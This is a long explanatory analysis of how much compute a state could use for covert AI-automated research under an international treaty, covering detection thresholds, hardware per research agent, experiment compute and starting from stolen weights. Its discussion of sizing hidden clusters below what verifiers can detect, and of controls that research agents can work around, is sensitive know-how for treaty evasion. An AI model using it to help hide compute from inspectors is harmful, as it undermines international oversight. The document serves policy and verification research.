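# How Small Could a Covert Automated AI Research Effort Be, and Could It Be Found?

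## What would a covert automated AI research effort consist of?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems, with people setting the goals and machines doing most of the work. Some researchers and policy groups want governments to limit it by international agreement because they fear that each generation of systems would build the next faster than anyone could check it. Suppose that states sign such an agreement, and one of them reports most of its AI chips to the others but hides the rest and continues the research in secret. How many chips would it need for the secret research to matter, and how many could it hide?

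No agreement of this kind is in force as of late 2026. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* lists preventing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement at a runaway pace, among the policies that governments could enforce with the help of inspectors. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States and China to use their September 2026 meeting to start buying time. The prospects of these proposals depend partly on whether anyone could detect cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that states that cannot verify a deal may have to forgo it even when they all want it.

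### The work and the hardware it uses

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write and run programs, read the output, and continue without a person prompting each step. An agent doing AI research might propose a new rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. It would then write the code, do one small training run with the new rule and one without, compare the results, and decide what to try next. Many copies of the agent can do this in parallel and share their results.

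Current AI systems still fall short of full automation. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware and progress, tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those tasks differ from building models at a leading laboratory, so the result is only weak evidence. It suggests that a covert effort begun now would rely on human researchers, who could reveal it.

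The hardware has three uses. The first is running the agents, which takes inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to read, reason and write. The second is checking the agents' ideas with trial training runs and tests, which takes experiment compute. The third is training a new model, which takes one long stretch of computing and applies the accumulated findings to produce a stronger system that can replace the agents.

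Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* divides the hardware of the largest AI developers in much the same way, into research, training and inference. Their totals are a poor guide to what a covert effort needs, because they include hardware that serves millions of customers, and a covert effort has no customers.

### Why research is harder to watch than a training run

Training a large model is fairly conspicuous. Thousands of chips work on it for months and must constantly exchange corrections to it, so they need very fast links, which until recently meant putting them on one site. A treaty can also cap the total number of operations used to train a model.

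Research agents need much less bandwidth between chips than large training runs do. Each copy, or small group of copies, can run on its own group of chips and exchange only text and code with the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a control meant to permit ordinary use of AI while blocking large training runs. Inspectors would confine chips to groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could carry the text that models produce, but not the updates that a large training run requires. Research agents would still be able to work under such a rule, and any experiment small enough to fit inside one group could still run.

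Research also has no specific moment at which the violation occurs. It produces know-how gradually, and no single experiment need be large or unusual. The presence of chips doesn't reveal their purpose either, since Epoch AI notes that the same data centers may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. Scher and Thiergart say inference is difficult to monitor because a verifier would have to know about all of it and watch all of it.

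Training is harder to spread across sites than research is, but the difference is shrinking. Scher and Thiergart expect that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and that a state breaking a ban would choose to work that way. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss of efficiency. However, a covert effort may eventually need a large training run to turn its ideas into a stronger model. That run would be easier to notice than the research before it, but it may come too late for detection to help.

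### Declared and undeclared hardware

Hardware is declared if its operator has reported it and its use to the other parties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of checking that declared chips did what the operator reported from the task of ruling out undeclared work. For the second task, inspectors have to rule out both unreported activity at known data centers and hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips. Here, a covert effort means one that runs on hidden hardware. Secret work inside a declared data center is a separate problem with its own remedies.

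Many of those remedies do not work on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues examine network taps and power sensors that inspectors could attach to AI chips, but inspectors cannot attach anything to chips they don't know exist. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work do apply to hidden hardware, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all of them as unclear. They class satellite images among the less robust supplements.

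States also monitor one another without the other side's cooperation, using satellites, signals interception and other methods. These are called national technical means, a term from American and Soviet arms control. Harack and colleagues consider such unilateral methods of limited use for enforcing rules about computation, because outsiders cannot reliably learn what a foreign machine is calculating. They see more value in using them to track the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investment in chips and power. Finding hidden hardware is closer to that broader task. Satellites cannot show whether a building runs research agents or chatbots, but this doesn't matter where the undeclared building is itself the breach.

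Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, and they remain the thing to track even when their owner spreads them over many buildings.

### A unit, and a sense of scale

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models require. Chips differ greatly in speed, so adding them up takes a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it from the peak rate at which a chip performs dense 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic now common in AI:

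H100e = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

These figures are specifications on paper, and real performance differs. The difference matters here because running agents depends heavily on a chip's memory and its links to other chips, which the formula leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that over one year computing capacity grew 2.6-fold while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. An H100e of new hardware therefore supports more agents than an H100e of old hardware, so any estimate in H100e needs a date.

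Power figures below are for IT power, the electricity drawn by the computers in a data center, excluding cooling and losses. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent. A worked example in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assigns 1.5 kilowatts of IT power to each installed H100. Newer chips use less power per H100e. Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI and the largest known in late 2026, has 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 megawatts, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. Chinese chips use more power per H100e, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts each.

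| Hardware | Computing power | Approximate IT power |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip | 1 H100e | 1.5 kW |
| A server with eight H100s | 8 H100e | 12 kW |
| A small cluster | 1,000 H100e | 0.85 to 2.1 MW, depending on the chip |
| A large cluster | 100,000 H100e | 85 to 210 MW, depending on the chip |
| Colossus 2, the largest site of 2026 | 1.475 million H100e | 1,246 MW |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 20 million H100e | about 20 GW |
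| World stock, late 2026 (extrapolated) | 40 to 50 million H100e | about 35 to 45 GW |

The figures for single sites are estimates, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were operating. The figure for late 2026 could easily be off by ten million H100e. It assumes that the stock has grown as fast as quarterly additions of new capacity, which Epoch AI finds have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

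A site of 100,000 H100e was the largest in the world in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and would now be about a fifteenth the size of Colossus 2. If a covert effort needs that much, a verifier is looking for something like a power station's customer. At the lower end, 1,000 H100e is roughly 400 of the Nvidia chips installed at Colossus 2. These fit in six of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which need only a room, and together they draw about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. Money is no great obstacle at that level either. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated in August 2026 that the site had cost $35.8 billion for 1.112 million H100e, or about $32 million per thousand, buildings included. The same calculation for the Huawei site gives about $79 million per thousand.

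### Who might try

A major state is the hardest case for a verifier because it has chips, engineers, its own models and security services to keep the secret. According to Epoch AI, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth, but it also counts computing power that Chinese users rent over the internet, some of it on machines abroad that Beijing could hardly hide. Ten percent of the stock at the end of 2025 is 2 million H100e. A state with that much could hold back 20,000 H100e, a sizable cluster, and reduce its declared total by only 1 percent.

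A smaller state starts with far less, since all countries other than the United States and China share the remaining 18 percent. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all of these chips, so most countries would have to import any chips they hid. A smaller state might also have to start with a published or stolen model.

A company is the third kind of actor. Some companies have more hardware than most states. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI owns 1.475 million H100e at Colossus 2 alone. But a company that cheats without its government's protection has to deceive that government, which can search its premises and question its staff. If the government does protect it, a foreign verifier faces much the same problem as with a state. Scher and Thiergart design for well-resourced states for this reason, and a major state is the main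 case in what follows.

### The two sizes

Whether a verifier can police hidden research depends on how two amounts of hardware compare. The smallest significant size is the least hardware with which a covert effort would change its owner's strategic position. The smallest detectable size is the least hardware that a given monitoring system would find with a stated probability within a stated time, such as a 90% chance within a year.

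S is the smallest significant size and D is the smallest detectable size, both in H100e. Verifiers can police hidden research only while S is greater than D, because then any effort large enough to matter is also large enough to find. Once S drops below D, some clusters are both worth running and likely to escape notice. For example, using invented numbers, if 20,000 H100e are enough to matter and monitoring reliably finds only clusters of 50,000 or more, verifiers could miss significant clusters between those sizes.

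S depends on how long the effort runs and on what counts as a change in strategic position, which is a judgment as much about politics as about computing. Running 2,000 H100e for five years supplies as many chip-hours as running 10,000 for one, but it gives rivals four more years to advance and pursuers four more years to find the effort. S also falls as methods improve. Harack and colleagues treat rapid algorithmic progress as a pessimistic assumption because it increases what a given quantity of hardware can do.

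D depends on who is looking and what they look for. Epoch AI's public tracker, which relies largely on satellite images and documents, generally includes sites planned for about 100 megawatts or more, and Epoch AI says smaller sites are harder to find. A hundred megawatts can power about 48,000 H100e with the Chinese chips at the Huawei site, 67,000 with H100s and 118,000 with the chips at Colossus 2. So when detection relies on power or heat, more efficient chips raise D even if the satellites stay the same. An intelligence service has better sources than a public tracker, but it is also looking for a site whose owner is trying to hide it.

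The time limit in the definition of D matters as much as the probability. A system that finds a cluster within two years gives little protection against an effort that produces results in one. Baker and colleagues design their scheme around the use of thousands of chips for several months, and deliberately leave smaller-scale activity alone. That boundary is sensible for large training runs, but whether it is also safe for research depends on how much hardware a useful population of agents and their experiments would need.

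## How much hardware does a population of AI research agents need?

Running a thousand AI agents on one of the strongest open-weight models (models published for anyone to run) takes about 17 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 43 H100e. On H200s, from the previous generation, the same agents might need ten times as much. Both figures cover only inference compute. How much research the agents would do is far less certain than how much hardware they need.

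### Memory

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted. Chips must hold all of them in fast memory to run the model, which sets a minimum:

memory for the model = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has about 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the hardware benchmark paper *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). Heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 0.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model alone fills ten of them. It fits on three of Nvidia's newer B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each. All the agents on a group of chips share one copy of the model, so the memory needed for the model is the same for one agent as for several hundred.

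Each agent also needs some memory of its own. Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. An agent's context consists of its instructions, the files it has opened, the output of its programs and its own earlier writing. The chips store intermediate results for every token in the context so that they don't have to reprocess the whole context for each new token.

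In measurements by Quilici and colleagues, a server with eight B300s ran 384 agent sessions at once and held about 43 million tokens of context in its chips' memory. A server with eight B200s, which have two thirds as much memory, ran 196 sessions and held 22 million tokens. Both servers held about 112,000 tokens per session. The B300 server has some 770 gigabytes more memory and held 21 million more tokens, so a token takes up at most about 37 kilobytes and a session at most about 4 gigabytes. A thousand agents would need about 4 terabytes for their contexts, five times as much as the model itself needs.

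Operators can go somewhat below this minimum because an agent that is waiting for a program to finish doesn't need its context on the chip. The server can move that context to ordinary memory. On the B200 server, nearly 20 percent of the context that agents reused came from ordinary memory.

### Throughput

Processing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so a token takes about 98 billion operations. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak, which would be enough for about 20,000 tokens.

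Chips generate text much more slowly than that because they have to fetch the parameters from memory for every token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators compensate by batching, or serving many agents together so that one fetch produces a token for each of them. Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches, since each expert receives only a small share of the tokens. DeepSeek achieves this by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling the requests, as DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) explains. Long contexts make batching less effective because each agent's stored context takes up memory, and the chips must also read it for every token the agent writes.

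A model reads more efficiently than it writes. It can process many input tokens at once, so the chip's arithmetic speed is the main limit on reading speed.

Real servers fall far below their theoretical peak. By DeepSeek's own figures from early 2025, as reported in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, each eight-chip server wrote an average of 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The models, V3 and R1, use 37 billion parameters per token, so DeepSeek achieved about 7 percent of the peak. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each server with eight H100s wrote 22,300 tokens a second or read 52,300. Those rates are about 10 and 24 percent of the peak.

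Running agents faster also takes more hardware. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reproduces measurements of a B300 chip running Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The chip produced 6,083 tokens a second in total when each user received 50 a second, but only 2,027 when each received 200. It could therefore serve about 120 agents at the slower speed and about 10 at the faster one. Making an agent four times as fast takes about twelve times the hardware, so an operator with few chips gets more total work from many slow agents.

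### The formula and a worked example

Because chips read and write at different rates, the formula has a term for each:

chips = (agents × tokens written per second per agent) ÷ (tokens written per second per chip) + (agents × new tokens read per second per agent) ÷ (tokens read per second per chip)

DeepSeek's public service, the first case, read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion in one day, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). This is an average of 7 million tokens read and 1.9 million written per second. Atlas Cloud gives the reading rate as 73,700 tokens a second per server, including stored text that the server reused. The formula then gives 131 servers for writing and 96 for reading, or about 1,800 chips in total. Users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so the service was writing about 93,000 replies at once, or about 50 per chip.

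Agents read far more than chatbots for every token they write. In Quilici and colleagues' tests of V4 Pro, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and produced 413 tokens of output. Nearly all of the input repeated earlier context, which the server could load from storage. If 5 percent was new, the server had to process 4,400 new input tokens for the median request.

Suppose an agent makes one such request every 30 seconds. It spends about 20 seconds writing at 20 tokens a second, and the rest waiting for the model to read or for a program to run. Averaged over the 30 seconds, it writes 14 tokens a second and reads 147 new ones. V4 Pro uses about a third more parameters per token than DeepSeek's 2025 models. Reducing the 2025 rates in proportion gives 1,400 tokens a second per chip for writing, based on DeepSeek's figure, and 4,900 for reading, based on LMSYS's.

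- Writing: 14 ÷ 1,400 = 0.01 chips per agent
- Reading: 147 ÷ 4,900 = 0.03 chips per agent

A thousand agents then need about 40 H100-class chips, 30,000 agents need 1,200, and a million need 40,000. Three quarters of these chips only process the agents' input.

The number of chips needed also depends on memory, and the larger of the memory and throughput requirements sets the total. One copy of the model and the contexts of a thousand agents take up about 4.9 terabytes, which is the memory of about 61 H100s. On chips as old as the H100, memory would therefore run out before throughput did.

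Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark from 2026, provides a more direct test. It replays real coding sessions, with long contexts and pauses while programs run, and adds agents until the system can no longer maintain a set speed. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that one GB300 chip supported 57.5 agents running V4 Pro at 20 tokens a second each. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a thousand agents need 43 H100e, 30,000 need 1,300 and a million need 43,000. These figures are very close to the formula's results, but partly by luck, because the 2025 rates came from older chips and much shorter contexts.

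At the power use of Colossus 2, 30,000 agents would draw about 1.1 megawatts of IT power and a million would draw about 37 megawatts. The benchmark's figure of 61,354 agents per megawatt is higher because Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* counts only the electricity used by the AI chips, not the rest of the server.

### Longer contexts, larger models and older chips

Hardware needs rise steeply with context length. In Quilici and colleagues' tests, one request in twenty had more than 404,000 tokens of input. If every agent held 404,000 tokens, a server with eight B300s could keep 106 contexts in its chips' memory instead of 384, and a thousand agents would need about 190 H100e. At a million tokens per agent, they would need about 470. Research agents may well have longer contexts than most, since they work on one problem for days, although they can also summarize their notes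 and start a fresh context.

Larger models need more memory and more arithmetic. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, which they believe are about the same size as K3. At half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, and they report that it doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s. K3 has 1.75 times as many parameters as V4 Pro, so it would need 1.75 times as much hardware if the arithmetic and the stored context grow in the same proportion.

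Older chips make the biggest difference. NVIDIA says the GB300 runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. At the H200's rated power of 700 watts, that is about two agents per chip. Two is probably too low, because NVIDIA wants to sell the newer product and "up to" describes the best case. Part of the gap comes from how the chips are linked. Vaughan reports that B300s in a single eight-chip server supported 21,053 agents per megawatt, about a third as many as GB300s in a 72-chip rack. V4 Pro would fill most of the memory of an eight-chip H200 server and leave little room for contexts, but an operator could recover some of the loss by connecting several servers. Even a 72-chip rack would fit within the groups of 128 that Scher and Thiergart's control on training would permit.

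| Hardware and workload | 1,000 agents | 30,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with 2025 serving rates | 40 H100e | 1,200 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| GB300 racks, measured in 2026 | 43 H100e | 1,300 H100e | 43,000 H100e |
| GB300 racks, model of Kimi K3's size | 76 H100e | 2,300 H100e | 76,000 H100e |
| B300 servers, 404,000-token contexts | 190 H100e | 5,600 H100e | 190,000 H100e |
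| H200 servers, from NVIDIA's comparison | 470 H100e | 14,000 H100e | 470,000 H100e |

The H100e ignores memory, so an H100 and an H200 each count as one, although the H200 has more and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports that an H100 handled 74 tokens a second in total when each user received 50 tokens a second from DeepSeek R1. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 for an H200 at the same speed per user. Different software may explain some of the gap, but R1 also has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each don't fit into the 640 gigabytes of an eight-chip H100 server. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that takes account of memory and of communication between chips. A verifier worried about agents would learn more from such an index than from a total in H100e.

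### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That many agents running V4 Pro would need about 520 GB300 chips, which is just over seven racks. On H200s, they might need 14,000 chips.

Anthropic also said its monitoring had analyzed more than a billion agent decisions during the month. Spread over 30,000 agents, that is about one decision every 80 seconds. If each decision is roughly one request to the model, Anthropic's agents make requests less than half as often as the agents in the worked example, perhaps because they wait longer for programs to finish. Longer waits reduce the throughput the agents need, but they reduce the memory needed only if the servers move idle contexts off the chips.

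Commercial prices are a reason to treat the low estimates with caution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for six days at a time. Each run used $1,000 to $1,250 of model credit, or $7 to $9 an hour. By comparison, a whole B300 rents for $3 an hour at retail, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, and one B300 ran 48 agent sessions in Quilici and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's profit, a more demanding model and the helper agents that each run started could all contribute to the difference, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributes. If hardware accounted for even a tenth of the price of these runs, 30,000 such agents would need about 20,000 H100e.

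### Why agents are not researchers

An agent writing 20 tokens a second produces about 900 words a minute and can work all 168 hours of the week, so it easily writes faster and works longer than a person. But research also requires choosing a promising question, recognizing a bad result and starting again, and the best independent test so far suggests that agents are poor at all of this.

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. They gave each question to an agent, which had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agents had written.

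Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents failed on judgment instead. They proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

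The agents could also see that their papers were poor. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never rethought the approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic reviewer could be used to train better research agents quickly. They can't tell whether this tool was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and it might have rejected any paper.

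The only human help during the runs was fixing one software fault, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a more readable rewrite. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. A larger population of agents doesn't correct a mistake that every copy tends to make.

Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and newer models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues also raise the more basic doubt that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open questions and how much on steadily improving a number that a computer can check.

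Agents are much better at the second kind of work. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, guided by an automatic score. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. Assuming 40-hour weeks and steady progress, 2.4 hours of an agent's time did as much as one hour of a researcher's. At that rate, an agent running around the clock would do the work of nearly two researchers on such a task.

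### A range for the conversion

A second way to estimate how much agents add to productivity is to look at companies that use them every day. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent put the gain from Mythos Preview at fourfold, and Anthropic believes the real figure is somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, applied standard economic models to the eightfold figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that code written with AI is as good and as concise as the older code.

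Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers (an invented number) and 30,000 agents. If the agents double the researchers' output, they add the work of 1,000 people, so it takes 30 agents to match one researcher. If they quadruple it, they add the work of 3,000 people, so it takes ten. With fewer researchers or a smaller gain, it could take close to 100 agents to match one researcher.

A fair range for late 2026 is therefore 1 to 100 agents per researcher. The low end applies to tasks with an automatic score, and the high end to ordinary research work with a modest gain in productivity. At that rate, 30,000 agents do the work of 300 to 30,000 people. The range holds only where human researchers choose the problems and check the results. Anthropic says its agents lead 26 percent of its AI research and development under supervision, and that none of the work it measured is fully autonomous. Kirgis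 and colleagues' results suggest that today's agents, in any number, contribute very little to open questions without supervision.

Staff spend much of their time checking agents' work because agents still fail often. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent delivered work a client would accept on 15.8 percent of a collection of real freelance projects. Few of those projects resemble AI research, but someone would have to sort good work from bad there too. A covert effort with a small trusted staff could run out of time to check work long before it ran out of chips for agents.

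Even if it took 100 agents to match one researcher, the hardware would be modest by the standards of large data centers. Matching a thousand researchers would then take 100,000 agents, which would need about 4,300 H100e on GB300s or 47,000 on H200s. But such a workforce would not speed up AI progress proportionally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up researchers' labor about fivefold would only double the overall pace. One reason to expect such a gap is that researchers would still have to wait for compute to test their ideas.

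## How much more compute do experiments and training take?

If each of 30,000 agents had one H100 for testing its ideas, the tests would use 30,000 H100s, while running the agents would take about 1,300 H100e on recent hardware. The allowance of one chip per agent is hypothetical but modest. AI companies' spending is similarly weighted towards experiments.

### How AI companies divide their compute

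Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) calculate that only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. The rest paid for trial runs, basic research, machine-generated training data and models it never released. Denain and Wu found much the same at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

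| Company and period | Research and development | Serving customers | Final training runs, as a share of research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% | unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% | 22.6% |
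| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12.3% |

The last column covers slightly different periods for the Chinese companies. The split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also compiled the spending behind the 2025 rows for the other three companies. The 2026 figures for Anthropic come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which calculated them partly from the filing and partly from its own estimates. Free access to Claude accounts for the remaining 7 percent.

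All these shares measure spending, not operations performed. Denain and Wu note that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail or wait for one another. Spending is still the better measure here, because a covert effort needs the chips even when they are idle.

A verifier who looks only for large training runs would therefore miss most of the hardware. The final run can use less compute while the research behind it uses more. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run, but more in total because OpenAI's research and development spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

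None of these companies reports how much compute its own agents use, but Anthropic has disclosed enough for a rough guess. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a two-thirds share for research would be about 800,000. Even if the 30,000 agents on its main internal platform need 20,000 H100e, which is a high estimate, they use less than 3 percent of the research hardware. That count omits agents on other platforms, and agent use is growing fast. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

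The same report describes a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. An effort short of chips would probably allocate them to its agents first and run fewer experiments, which would slow its research somewhat.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish a breakdown of their compute, for example every two weeks, and have outside auditors check it. If companies adopt the proposal, more detailed figures may become available. The paper's sample disclosure, which only illustrates the format, shows 64 percent of compute going to research that makes AI more capable and 19 percent to customers. It also lists separately a small amount of customer traffic that the company later uses for training. A covert effort with no customers would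 lack that source of data.

A covert effort would save little compute by dropping safety research. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research compute for safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

### Research that fits in small runs

Some research, such as making kernels faster, needs little more than a working model and a few chips. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, like multiplying two tables of numbers. An agent can rewrite a kernel, check that its outputs still match the original's, and time the new version, all on one server. Each improvement lets the effort do more work on the chips it already has.

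Testing a change to a prompt or tool also takes little compute, because the model's parameters stay the same and the test requires only inference. The agent runs the model on a few hundred tasks with and without the change and counts the successes.

Research on training data takes somewhat more compute. To test whether a new filter removes bad text, an agent trains one small model on the filtered text and another on the original, then compares them. The result often holds for larger models, but it can fail because a large model can learn from text that only makes a small one perform worse.

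Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. An environment supplies the tasks and the scoring, for example a broken program and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. Agents can write thousands of environments and discard the faulty ones without training anything, but finding out whether the rest improve a large model requires training the model on them. This training uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time writing out its attempts. Denain and Wu assume it achieves a much smaller share of a chip's peak rate than ordinary training does.

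Small runs are least reliable for testing changes to how a model is built and trained from scratch, such as how it divides work among its experts or the rule that adjusts its parameters after each batch of text. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations of this general kind in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, so an effort with a fixed stock of chips could develop fewer of them over time. However, Barnett doubts that caps on compute alone would slow innovation much, which suggests that many useful ideas can still be developed through small experiments.

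### Why small runs can mislead

Researchers measure a model's loss during training, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls in a regular way as compute increases, and a scaling law describes the curve:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute used for training, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α depend on the training method. Lowering A reduces the removable part of the loss by the same proportion at every scale, while raising α reduces it by a proportion that grows with scale. A researcher can't tell from one small run which of the two has changed.

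In an invented example, the removable loss is 1.00 × C^(−0.050) with the old method and 0.97 × C^(−0.045) with the new one, where C is compute as a multiple of that used in a small test. In the small test, the new method's removable loss is 3 percent lower, and the old method would need 84 percent more compute to match it. The two methods are equal at about 440 times the test's compute. At 10,000 times, the new method's removable loss is 1.6 percent higher, so choosing it is equivalent to losing about a quarter of the compute. A small test can also lead a researcher to reject a method that would have been better at full scale.

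Researchers guard against this by running a series of tests of increasing size and fitting a curve to the results. Four tests that use 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of the full run's compute add up to about 11 percent of it, and the largest test accounts for nine tenths of that total. Nine such series use about as much compute as training the model. A research group can try hundreds of ideas at the smallest size but only a few at the largest.

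Loss doesn't capture everything either. Two changes that each help may conflict when combined, and some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes an Anthropic team, Science of Scaling, that tries to reduce such uncertainty before the company commits compute. These checks also take time. Berg and Ho (2025) suggest in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the need for trial runs may help explain why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

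### Starting from open or stolen weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, its trained parameters, can train it further without repeating the original training. The saving depends on how large that training was:

chip-hours = training operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

According to Berg and Ho, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. An H800 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, and Denain and Wu assume that training achieves 15 to 35 percent of that. At 25 percent, training GPT-4 would take about 2,700 H800s running for a year. An effort that starts with finished weights avoids both this training and the experiments that preceded it.

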